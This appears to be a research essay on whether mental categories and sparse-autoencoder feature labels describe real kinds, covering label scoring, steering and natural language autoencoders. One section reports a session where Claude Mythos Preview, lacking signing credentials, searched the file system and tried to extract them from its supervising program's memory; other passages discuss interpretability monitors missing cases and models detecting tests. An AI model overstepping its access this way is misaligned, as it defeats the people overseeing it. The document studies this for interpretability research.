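In *Cognitive Kinds*, Khalidi (2023) would keep a mental category that explains and predicts what people do, even if it matches no brain structure. Such a category corresponds to what he calls a real kind. He uses "kind" for something in the world and "category" for our concept of it. Science aims for categories that match the kinds.

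Khalidi defines real kinds as "nodes in causal networks". A real kind is a property, or a loose cluster of properties, with systematic causal connections to other properties. Khalidi suggests picturing it as a point in a diagram of causes and effects, with many arrows running to and from it. Because of these connections, what researchers learn about some members of a kind will usually hold for others. By contrast, "memories formed on a Tuesday" is a clear category, but knowing that a memory belongs to it tells you almost nothing else about the memory.

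Members of a real kind can differ in their properties and physical structure. Insects and vertebrates have very different eyes, but both use them to see. A single structure can also have several functions. Feathers, for example, keep a bird warm and help it fly. Biologists do not conclude that sight or flight is unreal, and Khalidi sees no reason to treat mental categories more strictly.

In *Episodic Memory* (2023), a later chapter of the same book, he argues that episodic memory is a real kind. He accepts that researchers are unlikely to find, for each memory, a physical trace with an unbroken causal connection to the original event. But he thinks the brain has a capacity whose function is to produce representations connected to a person's past. He locates the traces at the neuroscientist David Marr's computational level, which describes what a system does and why, but not how.

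The feeling of remembering an event usually comes with a connection to the past, though people sometimes have this feeling about an event they were only told about. In one argument, Khalidi takes this pattern as a sign that the feeling and the connection have a common cause, a capacity dedicated to memory.

Javier Gomez-Lavin, in *What's (episodic) memory good for anyway?*, suggests that a combination of imagination, perception, judgement and belief could do the work of episodic memory, an idea he finds in William James. He also worries that Khalidi's view is hard to test. When brain scans show that remembering and imagining overlap, Khalidi can say that two capacities share the same neural resources, so it is unclear what evidence would count against him. Khalidi answers by pointing to double dissociations, in which one patient loses a first capacity but keeps a second, and another patient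 shows the reverse. Such cases make his view testable, but a dissociation between episodic memory and general knowledge would not show that episodic memory is separate from imagination, and the patient K.C. had lost both.

Khalidi also claims that mental kinds often won't match neural kinds, because scientists define mental kinds partly by a person's history and surroundings. Zina Ward objects in *The Individuation of Cognitive Kinds* that false memories come from the same system as true ones but have no connection to a real event. She concludes that this connection can't be what makes something an episodic memory. Khalidi replies that a state is an episodic memory because the memory capacity produced it, and that the memory trace only determines which event it is a memory of. Ward points out that scientists could also define a pattern of neural firing by its origin. Her argument weakens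 Khalidi's case for a mismatch between mental and neural kinds, but episodic memory could still be a real kind.

Andonovski and colleagues set a higher standard. They think episodic memory is not a real kind if it shares all its processes with imagination, because there would be nothing distinctive to generalize about. Khalidi could answer that we could still generalize about the whole capacity, such as how memories differ from daydreams in accuracy.

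But Andonovski and colleagues also doubt that the processes are all shared. Some neurons in the hippocampus respond to the boundaries between events, and their activity predicts how well people will remember later. In a study of teenagers and young adults, connectivity within the supposed common network was strongly related to the quality of their memories but only marginally to how they imagined the future. Andonovski and colleagues tentatively propose that some processes are dedicated to preserving records of individual events, but leave open whether these form a single system. The category of episodic memory may therefore fit the brain better than its critics expected.

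### Several lists for several purposes

Perhaps there is no single correct list of mental categories. *How to build a cognitive ontology* proposes to classify the tasks that researchers use, and illustrates the method with working memory. In one common task, people repeat a series of digits. In another, the n-back task, they have to keep updating what they hold in mind as new items arrive. Researchers would collect such tasks from published papers and group them by several criteria, such as the brain activity they produce or how similar experts think they are. They would then combine the groupings, giving more weight to the criteria that matter for their purpose, and test the result in use. They would choose names last, perhaps with separate names for maintaining information and manipulating it.

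The example is hypothetical, but its reasoning is plausible. "Working memory" covers tasks that make different demands, but a separate concept for every task would allow no generalizations. The best division between these extremes may depend on its purpose. For example, a doctor tracking dementia might classify episodic memory tasks differently from a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses.

Burnston goes further and argues that behaviour is explained by how the brain processes information for the task at hand, not by mental functions such as memory and attention. The names of these functions only help researchers notice which differences between tasks may matter. On this view, there need not be a fact about whether someone describing last year's holiday is using memory or imagination. This seems too strong. K.C. lost access to every event in his life at once, which is easier to explain as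 damage to some general capacity than as a collection of failures at separate tasks.

If every purpose justified its own list, no list could be wrong. *How to build a cognitive ontology* includes a step for evaluating the result but leaves the details of evaluation and weighting to future research. Khalidi's account of kinds offers a limit. He agrees that several real kinds can lie close together and that researchers may choose which to study, but he holds that their interests only select among existing causal structures. On this view, the doctor and the psychologist can both be right, as long as each list supports predictions.

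### Describing whole persons

These proposals all concern the categories that scientists should use. Philosophers have also asked what would happen to folk psychology, the everyday vocabulary of mental states, if science abandoned its categories. In the 1980s Paul and Patricia Churchland argued for eliminative materialism, the view that folk psychology is a primitive theory of how the mind works and that neuroscience will eventually replace it. The failure to match everyday categories to brain regions could look like evidence for this view.

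Dewhurst thinks that folk psychological terms such as "believes" and "brave" describe how people tend to behave, and that folk psychology was never a theory of what happens inside the head. When people say that someone believes something, they mean that the person is likely to act as though it were true. People used these terms successfully for millennia without knowing anything about neurons. The tendencies they describe are as real as the tendency of a sugar cube to dissolve in water. Dewhurst draws here on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that mental terms pick out "real patterns" in the behaviour of whole persons, which someone looking only at the details of the brain would miss.

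On this reading, "she remembers her wedding" is true if she can describe the day, recognize the guests in photographs and correct other people's mistakes about it. It remains true whether her brain has a memory system, a general simulation system or something nobody has thought of. Neuroscientists could still drop "episodic memory" from their own categories, and Dewhurst encourages them to revise any that do not suit their work.

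This fits bravery better than it fits memory. Suppose a man has heard his family talk about a childhood accident so often that he believes he remembers it. He may say and do everything that someone who remembered it would. Most people would still say that he doesn't really remember it, because his account comes from his family and not from the accident. So the everyday word "remember" seems to involve a claim about causes as well as behaviour. Dewhurst could reply that these causes are part of the man's life story and need not involve any particular brain mechanism, but the man can't remember the accident unless some trace of it has lasted in him.

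Defining everyday mental words so that neuroscience findings cannot discredit them also limits what neuroscientists can discover. If remembering is a pattern in what a whole person does, they cannot discover it by finding where memory happens in the brain.

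## How are features named, and how accurate are the names?

According to Dewhurst, everyday mental words describe how a whole person tends to behave. A feature label applies such words to one small part of a network, so its accuracy depends on what that part responds to and what it does. An SAE typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, far more than people can inspect by hand, so language models write most of the labels and other language models check them.

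### Writing and scoring a label

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out a typical procedure:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of a collection of web text. Record how strongly the feature fires on every token, as a whole number from 0 to 10.
2. Find the 20 fragments on which the feature fires most strongly. Show five of them to GPT-4, with the numbers, and ask it to suggest what makes the feature fire. Its answer is the label.
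3. Give the label to a second model, GPT-3.5, with ten new fragments. Five are from among those with strong activations and five are random. GPT-3.5 guesses how strongly the feature fires on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. This is the label's score.

Researchers call this a simulation score. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses two simpler tests. In detection, the scoring model is given the label and predicts which passages the feature fires on. In fuzzing, it is given passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the feature fires on those tokens.

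### Why a wrong label can score well

GPT-4 has not seen the fragments in step 3, so a high score is some evidence that the label fits more than the five examples it was based on. But half of the new fragments are strong activations from the same collection of text. If the strongest activations give a misleading picture of the feature, the test will confirm the mistake. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a second kind of circularity, in which language models both write the labels and grade them, so errors that the models share can go unnoticed.

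Researchers ran into the first problem before they automated labelling. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. In one dataset, the sentences that activated the neuron most looked like song titles. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones had nothing to do with song titles. Someone with only the first dataset would have labelled the neuron "song titles", and more top sentences from that dataset would have supported the label. Neurons in the 2021 study showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets, according to *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023).

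The random fragments in step 3 should expose a label that is too broad, but there are too few of them. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". To catch the mistake, the test needs a fragment that contains "2001". If a share $p$ of all fragments contain it, the chance that at least one of five random fragments does is

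$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If "2001" appears in one fragment in a thousand, this chance is about 0.5%. The label would nearly always get a perfect score, even though the neuron does not respond to half of what the label covers.

Huang and colleagues then tested real labels, which GPT-4 had written for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing things the label covered. They also searched a large body of text for whatever made the neuron fire. The neurons fired on only 64% of the items their labels covered, and the labels covered only 50% of the items that made the neurons fire. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not fire in a sentence about buying groceries on Thursday but fired in one about the Declaration of Independence.

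The labels carried some information, since labels paired with neurons at random predicted nothing. But among these 300, labels with higher scores were not more accurate. All the scores were above 0.8, so a correlation would have been hard to detect.

SAE features usually have clearer meanings than neurons, but their labels can go wrong in the same way. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, describes one feature as responding to web development instructions. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that new text written from this description did not activate the feature, which responds to code in the programming language Dart. Another feature was labelled as responding to third-person singular verbs, but its trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. The label fit the examples, since "Hates" is such a verb, but it was far too broad. The paper uses these cases to promote its own labelling method,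 so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

Writing new text from a label tests the label more strictly than finding more top examples does, because the test cases come from the label rather than the feature. *SAGE* (2025) scores labels this way. A language model writes sentences from the label alone, and a sentence counts as a success if it activates the feature at more than half of the highest activation in the feature's original top ten examples.

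### Weak activations and near misses

A label based on a feature's strongest activations may not describe the text on which the feature fires weakly. Suppose a feature fires strongly on reports of fraud trials and weakly on legal writing of every kind. Its top examples would all be about fraud, but "fraud" would describe most of its activity poorly. Some newer tests therefore sample the whole range of activations, such as Kim and colleagues' test, which takes five examples from each of four levels. The problem is smaller for Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview because it flagged a transcript only if a feature's peak activation was in the 99th percentile of a reference set.

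Detection tests usually compare passages that activate a feature with random passages, hardly any of which are near misses. For a feature labelled "deception", near misses include sarcasm, an honest mistake, and a novel in which a character lies. Without such examples, a scoring model might do just as well with the label "betrayal" or "crime fiction".

Two recent papers use harder comparisons. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), half of the inactive test passages are near misses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds up to 50 passages per feature in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. Both papers choose these passages by the model's activations, so they would include sarcasm or fiction only by chance. Testing a deception label against sarcasm or fiction requires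 collecting examples of each.

### How stable are the scores?

An individual feature's score also depends heavily on which examples happen to be drawn. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features in each of two models and repeated the process with different random draws of examples. On three of their four measures, including simulation and detection, the ten best features in one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best in another draw from the same text. The meanings of the labels and the average scores stayed similar across draws.

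A high score for one feature is therefore weak evidence about that feature. Averages over many features are less noisy, but they are also hard to interpret, because even features of networks with random, untrained weights can score well.

Kim and colleagues try to make up for unreliable scores by having three different language models label each feature. If the models agree, the label is more likely to be right, though the models may share a bias. If they disagree, a person looks at the examples to find out why. Sometimes the models have all missed a pattern, such as a shared spelling. In other cases, the feature fires on passages with nothing in common, so no label would be correct.

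### Labels for inputs and labels for effects

These tests all concern the text that activates a feature. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) also examines what features do to the model's output. One feature fires mainly on sentences about competition in business, but amplifying it promotes the concept of war. Phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two ideas, but few people would guess the effect from a label like "business competition".

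They compared the usual labels, which describe a feature's inputs, with labels that describe its effects. One way to get an effect label is to multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn activations into next-token predictions. The result shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. Another is to amplify the feature on random prompts and record which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, a language model then summarises the list of tokens.

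Researchers tested whether a label captured a feature's effect by steering the model with that feature and, separately, with two others chosen at random. A judge model then tried to pick which of the three resulting sets of text matched the label. Labels based on a feature's inputs usually did worse on this test than labels based on its effects, but better at predicting which sentences would activate the feature. Labels that combined both kinds of information generally did best.

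Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the effect label described a broader concept. For another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made more sense together, as with a feature that fires on political events and promotes words for days, weeks and months. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation. So even an accurate input label often describes only part of what a feature does.

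Some recent evidence is more favourable to input labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, took labels from the tags that users add to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched tags to features by how well each feature's activity predicted the tag, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. When they steered these features, the model's text included the tagged topic almost as well as when they asked the model for it. Features with Neuronpedia labels did much worse. They also used a direct measure of each feature's effect on output to select features, but leaving this out made only a modest difference.

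These labels were mostly topics, such as baseball. A text about baseball usually stays on baseball, so a feature that detects the topic will often also promote it. There is less reason to expect this of features for conduct, because a passage about deception can just as easily continue with someone exposing the lie.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found much poorer agreement between features' activity and their effects. For each task, it selected the ten features with the largest activation-based scores and steered them by a quarter of a standard deviation. In four sets of results, the score and the steering effect had opposite signs in 21% to 50% of cases, where 50% is no better than chance. The steering was too gentle for unnaturally strong activations to explain the mismatch.

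Effect labels are also limited, because a feature's effects may vary with context, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out, and with the strength of the steering. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature labeled "AI self-disclaimer" in the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. At the highest steering strength, none did, although the label implies that strengthening the feature should preserve the disclaimers. At a medium strength, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent.

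### A label that fits the topic but not the role

Strengthening a feature linked to misconduct can likewise make Claude Mythos Preview more cautious. Anthropic's main example is a feature for "unsafe and risky code". In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. When the model reported that it had no signing credentials, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. The feature was active on and off throughout, and most strongly when the model suggested tools for reading that memory, so the label describes the topic accurately.

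To test the feature's role, Anthropic reran the session with the feature at different strengths. Both suppressing and amplifying it made the model look for credentials less often. With the feature suppressed, the model did the task by ordinary means, whereas with it amplified, the model stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and refused to continue. It still wrote coherently at these higher strengths, so the steering had not simply broken it. In some other settings, a moderate increase in the feature made misconduct more likely, and the model mostly refused only at higher strengths.

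Anthropic's explanation is that the feature encodes both the risky action and a negative attitude to it, so slight amplification makes the action more salient and strong amplification triggers a refusal. As evidence, it reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all negative, including "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". The similarity was only 0.13 on a scale where 1 means the same direction, although unrelated directions in such a large space are usually even closer to zero.

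An engineer who took the label to name a cause of misconduct would suppress the feature. That would have worked in this session, but in a session where the feature made the model refuse, suppressing it could make the model more reckless. This second outcome is a prediction from Anthropic's explanation, not a result of the experiment.

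## Should the search start from human concepts or from the network's activity?

The labels in these tests all came from existing words. If a network divides up its work in a way that doesn't match English words, even the best English phrase will misdescribe the feature. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki thinks his field has had this problem for more than a century.

### Buzsáki's case for starting with the brain

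In *The Brain from Inside Out* (2019), Buzsáki argues that neuroscientists took a list of words from philosophy and psychology and searched the brain for something to match each one, an approach he calls working from the outside in. He published an earlier version of the argument, which a journal had rejected in 2001, in *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* (2020). In a 2020 lecture, described in APS's *The Brain from Inside Out*, he traced the list to the chapter titles of William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), which include "Memory", "Sensation" and "Imagination". Nobody had first established that these were separate things in the brain.

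One of Buzsáki's examples is theta, a rhythm in the electrical activity of the hippocampus. His teacher Endre Grastyán, who worked with cats, connected theta with the orienting response, in which an animal turns its attention to something new. Cornelius Vanderwolf, who worked with rats, connected it with voluntary movement. The first term describes how the brain takes in information, while the second describes how it acts. Buzsáki tried to refute Vanderwolf by finding theta in animals that were keeping still. But critics could reply that the animal was planning to move, and nobody could say what planning was in terms of neurons. After 50 years and hundreds of experiments, researchers still had not agreed on a term for what theta accompanies.

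Buzsáki would begin with the activity and ask what it does for the animal. His example in Scientific American's *How the Brain ‘Constructs’ the Outside World* is place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that researchers named for firing when the rat is in a particular spot. In 2008 Buzsáki and Eva Pastalkova trained rats to alternate between the left and right arms of a maze, with 15 seconds in a running wheel before each choice. While a rat ran in the wheel, the neurons fired briefly, one after another, in a sequence that depended on which way the rat was about to turn. A few place cells should have fired the whole time, because a rat in a wheel stays in one place, but none of the hundreds of neurons they recorded did. Buzsáki concludes that "place cells", "memory cells" and "planning cells" are names for one mechanism in different circumstances.

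He also proposed a way to measure how much a name leaves out. Researchers would record many neurons together and predict when one of them fires, first from the animal's behaviour, such as its position, and then from the activity of the other neurons. If the group tracked only position, the two predictions would be about equally good. If the second were much better, the neurons would also be tracking something else, such as smell or past experience. This is easier to apply to a language model, because a feature's strength is an exact function of the activations, so they can in principle predict it perfectly. The gap between a label's simulation score and a perfect score is therefore a rough measure of what the label misses, although it also includes errors by the model that uses the label to predict the feature's activity.

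### Why activity alone is not enough

In *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, Poeppel and Adolfi (2020) object that researchers cannot learn from activity what to look for. In one part of a barn owl's brain, neurons receive signals through fibres of systematically varying length, so the signals arrive with different delays, which helps the owl locate sounds in the dark. Poeppel and Adolfi doubt that anyone would have measured the delays so carefully without already knowing that owls can do this.

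Knowing the hardware completely does not remove the difficulty. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone has not explained the worm's behaviour. Poeppel and Adolfi also consider a computer chip running an old video game. They say that even with a full description of the chip, working out what it is doing would be impossible, extraordinarily difficult or a matter of luck. Similarly, researchers can read every number in a language model and still need a hypothesis about what the numbers are for.

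Poeppel and Adolfi add that Buzsáki uses psychological words himself. He first described sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of activity in the hippocampus, in purely physical terms, but he describes their function as exploring options and predicting outcomes. They call this pattern an "implementation sandwich", with a description of the neurons between two layers of psychology.

Their other complaint is that Buzsáki judges psychology by its vaguest words. Researchers who study speech look in the brain for syllables and the features that distinguish speech sounds, rather than for "language", and they have found neural activity that corresponds to both. These units came from comparing languages and studying how children learn to talk, not from studying the brain. This is a good answer to the claim that inherited categories are unproductive, but it depends on decades of work refining those categories,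 and no one has done comparable work on "deception" in language models.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Poeppel and Adolfi accept that starting from the brain can work if researchers acknowledge the background knowledge they bring, and Buzsáki, in his book's *Epilogue*, does not insist that his approach is the only one.

### Where human concepts enter

Probes and concept vectors are outside-in methods, because researchers choose the concept and the examples before they look at the activations. Anthropic's emotion vectors, for example, start from emotion words. An advantage is that anyone can read the examples and argue that they illustrate something else. The disadvantage, which Gall would also have faced with a brain scanner, is that given enough stories about acquisitive people, researchers would almost certainly find a direction for acquisitiveness, whether or not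 the model treats it as a single thing.

Researchers usually present SAE dictionaries as starting from the network's activity, because nobody tells an SAE which concepts to find, but human choices still shape much of the process. People choose the text on which the SAE trains. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the training loss favours common topics, in which case a dictionary trained on web pages will reflect what people write about on the web. People also set the size of the dictionary in advance, so a concept may be missing because the model lacks it or because the dictionary had no room for it. When the features look meaningless, researchers tend to change the settings and train again, which amounts to informal supervision with human concepts as the standard.

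Researchers also select features when they publish their results. Nobody can discuss 34 million features, so papers describe the ones that seem interesting, and a feature is much more likely to seem interesting if it matches something people already have a word for. Features that match no human concept therefore have little chance of being described. This means that published examples such as the Golden Gate Bridge and sycophantic praise can't support the conclusion that the model divides the world much as people do.

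Buzsáki criticizes neuroscientists who start with a brain pattern and search the existing psychological vocabulary for a match. A labelling model does something very similar with a feature's top examples. Buzsáki would also want to know what the feature does for the system. Labels based on a feature's effects partly answer this, but most labels describe only what makes the feature fire. So the interpretation of a labelled dictionary is mostly outside-in, even though the method for finding its directions is inside-out.

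### Comparing the two approaches

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of method on the same concepts. They sampled 500 labels from Neuronpedia for each of four layers, two from each of two Gemma 2 models. For each label, a language model wrote responses that expressed the concept. The supervised methods learned from 144 examples, half with the concept and half without. The test examples included near misses, which used a related word in a different sense.

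In the detection test, each method scored how strongly a passage expressed the concept. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a passage with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary requests while the researchers pushed it towards the concept. A judge model gave each answer three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2, for expressing the concept, following the request and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

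| Method | Detection (0.5–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs were not competitive on either task. But the two SAE rows use the same dictionaries. The first row uses the feature to which Neuronpedia had attached the label. The second uses whichever feature best separated the training examples, and detection rises from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionaries evidently contained fairly good detectors for many of these concepts, and the labels often led to the wrong feature. However, the detection task was not very demanding, since a classifier that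 only counted words scored 0.914.

The design also favoured the supervised methods. Both the test passages and the supervised methods' training examples came from the wording of each label. If a label was wrong about its feature, the feature was tested on something it had never responded to, while a supervised direction could still learn the label's concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the result.

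Better detection did not lead to better steering. Choosing a feature from examples slightly lowered the steering score, and linear probes, which were among the best detectors, steered worse than the SAE features. A probe can find information in the activations without finding a direction that the model uses to produce the concept. Outside-in methods have this problem as much as dictionaries do.

Later papers got better steering from SAEs by choosing features differently. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features that respond to a concept from those that promote it. One feature fired strongly on the word "primary", but strengthening it made the model repeat "school", as if completing "primary school". Features that scored high for their effect on output gave more coherent results, even when they scored low for detecting the concept.

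Jørgensen and Hansen, who chose features with tags from Stack Exchange, replied to *AxBench* more directly. On the larger Gemma model, Wu and colleagues had found steering scores of 0.191 and 0.140 for SAE features at the two layers, against 0.602 and 0.580 for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. With tags from several of the sites, Jørgensen and Hansen's features scored about the same as LoRA but below prompting. The comparison is inexact because the two studies used different concepts and layers. Prompting also scored higher with their tags than with Neuronpedia's labels, which suggests that the tags were easier to write about. Their method steered a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, poorly.

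Jørgensen and Hansen's result supports using dictionaries as a source of directions, but it gives less support to the idea that dictionaries let researchers do without human categories, because the improvement came from choosing features using categories that people had already applied to posts. They treat an SAE as a set of probes whose labels nobody knows yet. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also uses an outside-in method. It reports that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer, and that features similar to a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well.

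### Translating activations into English

A newer method does away with the dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of models to translate activations into English and back. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe how a natural language autoencoder (NLA) works. Both of its parts start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes four or five short fragments of text. The second, the reconstructor, reads only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers reward the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is close to the original $\mathbf{h}$, and report the fraction of variance explained:

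$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation, so a system that always returned the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. For three Claude models, the score was between about 0.6 and 0.8.

Although an NLA starts from the network's activity, its vocabulary comes from a language model's summaries of ordinary text. The reconstruction score doesn't require the verbalizer's text to be English or to mean anything to a person, since a private code would score as well if the reconstructor could decode it. Two other parts of the training keep the text readable. Before the main training, the verbalizer learns from summaries, written by Claude, of the text that came before each activation. A penalty then discourages it from moving far from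 the style of those summaries.

An NLA's text can therefore express only what English can, and in practice only what fits into a few fragments. If the model uses a distinction that English has no word for, the verbalizer has to approximate it or leave it out. Such distinctions may account for some of the 20–40% of variance that the text fails to recover, but so may the text's brevity or the reconstructor's mistakes, and the score doesn't separate these causes.

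The explanations can still be useful. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes treated English-speaking users as if they were Russian, and the NLA's explanations reflected this although nothing in the prompts suggested it. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. In another test, the model was writing a rhyming couplet and, according to the explanation, planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, rebuilt the activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

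Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation, and that the text can still be wrong about what the activation does. Their best example is that NLA explanations sometimes describe a model as believing that someone is testing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a measure based on these explanations changed as expected when they made prompts more or less realistic, or steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested. Some internal state therefore distinguishes tests from real use. But a state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looks would pass the same checks, and "belief" would be the wrong word for it.

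More training doesn't reliably correct the descriptions. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), NLAs make false claims about the text the model has read, and the rate doesn't fall as training continues. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether NLAs could reveal hidden knowledge and detect when a hint had misled the model or the model had made something up. Every score rose early in training, but some later fell. Bazzani and Mossing also extended the method to use activations from several layers and positions and to reduce false claims.

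Other ways of turning activations into text rely on human words too. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two. An Activation Oracle is a model trained to answer questions about an activation, so a person has to think of the question first. The logit lens treats a middle layer as if it were the last one and reads off the most likely next tokens, so its descriptions contain only tokens from the model's vocabulary.

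### Concepts without names

Researchers can use chess to look for concepts that people lack, because they can test whether someone has learned a chess concept without putting it into words. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a program that became far stronger than any human player by playing against itself. They compared the line of play AlphaZero selected in a position with lines it rejected, and computed directions in its activations that distinguished the two.

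Most such directions might be meaningless or already familiar to chess players, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They tried to teach each one to a weaker version of AlphaZero by training it on positions that illustrated the concept, and kept the direction only if the weaker version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. They also tested for novelty by checking whether activations from AlphaZero's own games accounted for the direction better than activations from human games did.

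Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. All four improved. This suggests that the concepts were new to people but learnable, although four players are a small sample and practice may explain some of the gain. The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without names for them. A direction that helps a student choose better moves in unfamiliar positions is also arguably a real kind in Khalidi's sense, because what the student learns from some cases holds for others.

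The same approach would be harder to use on a language model. In chess, researchers can judge whether a student has understood a concept by comparing the student's move with AlphaZero's. Most of what a language model writes has no such clear standard, so researchers would find it harder to tell a new concept from a meaningless direction.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for the concepts that people and models need to share. They add a new word to a model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word at the model's input. In their first demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made its answers more varied.

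In a second paper that year, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt and colleagues trained new words for flattery, incorrect answers and some of the concepts from *AxBench*, then asked the model to define each word. They tested each definition by putting it into a prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. This is stricter than judging whether a definition sounds right, because a definition that leaves out something important should fail to reproduce the behaviour.

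So far, the researchers have chosen most of these concepts themselves, which makes the method outside-in. It shows that a model can learn a new word for a concept people already have, but not yet that people can learn a concept from a language model. Surprisingly, some of the definitions included words that human readers would not connect with the concept but that had a similar effect on the model. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. If a model can use a familiar English word in a way people would not recognize, a description of its activations could work for the model and still mislead the reader.

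## Do features come in a natural size?

A feature's name, whether familiar or invented, describes the model only if the model treats the thing named as a unit. But the features depend on the dictionary size that researchers choose. A small dictionary may have one feature for mathematics where a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry. If the model had a fixed stock of basic concepts, the features should stop changing once the dictionary had room for all of them, but nobody has yet found a size at which this happens.

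### Feature splitting

Base64 encodes any computer file as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature that fired on base64 text. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it: one for letters, one for digits and one for stretches that encode ordinary text. This is called feature splitting.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a similar case when they looked for features that track the first letter of a word in Google's Gemma 2 2B. One dictionary had separate features for capital and lower-case L. To detect such splits, they trained a probe on the most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on. The second feature made the probe much more accurate for L but made little difference for N. They do not consider this kind of splitting a problem, since both features are easy to recognize and anyone who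 wants "starts with L" can combine them.

But splitting limits what a good label can show. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that an SAE can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one of the network's features into several. Even if each of the three base64 labels perfectly predicted when its feature fires, researchers still would not know whether the model treats base64 as one thing or three.

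### Feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues also studied a feature that fired on most words beginning with S. It did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word and a probe could read its first letter from the activations. A different feature, which fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT", was active instead.

This second feature also carried the first letter. Its direction pointed towards "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as the main feature's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the activations. When the researchers removed the feature, the model's preference for the correct first letter dropped sharply. When they deleted its "starts with S" component first, removing the rest had no significant effect.

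Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It makes both labels misleading, because the "starts with S" feature does not fire on every word that starts with S, and "short" describes only part of what the second feature does. Someone who reads only a feature's top examples will not notice the gap, because those examples show only where the feature fires. If a "deception" feature had a similar gap for insider trading, a monitor that relied on it would miss those cases.

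Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because they included a case only if the main feature did not activate at all and a single other feature had by far the largest effect.

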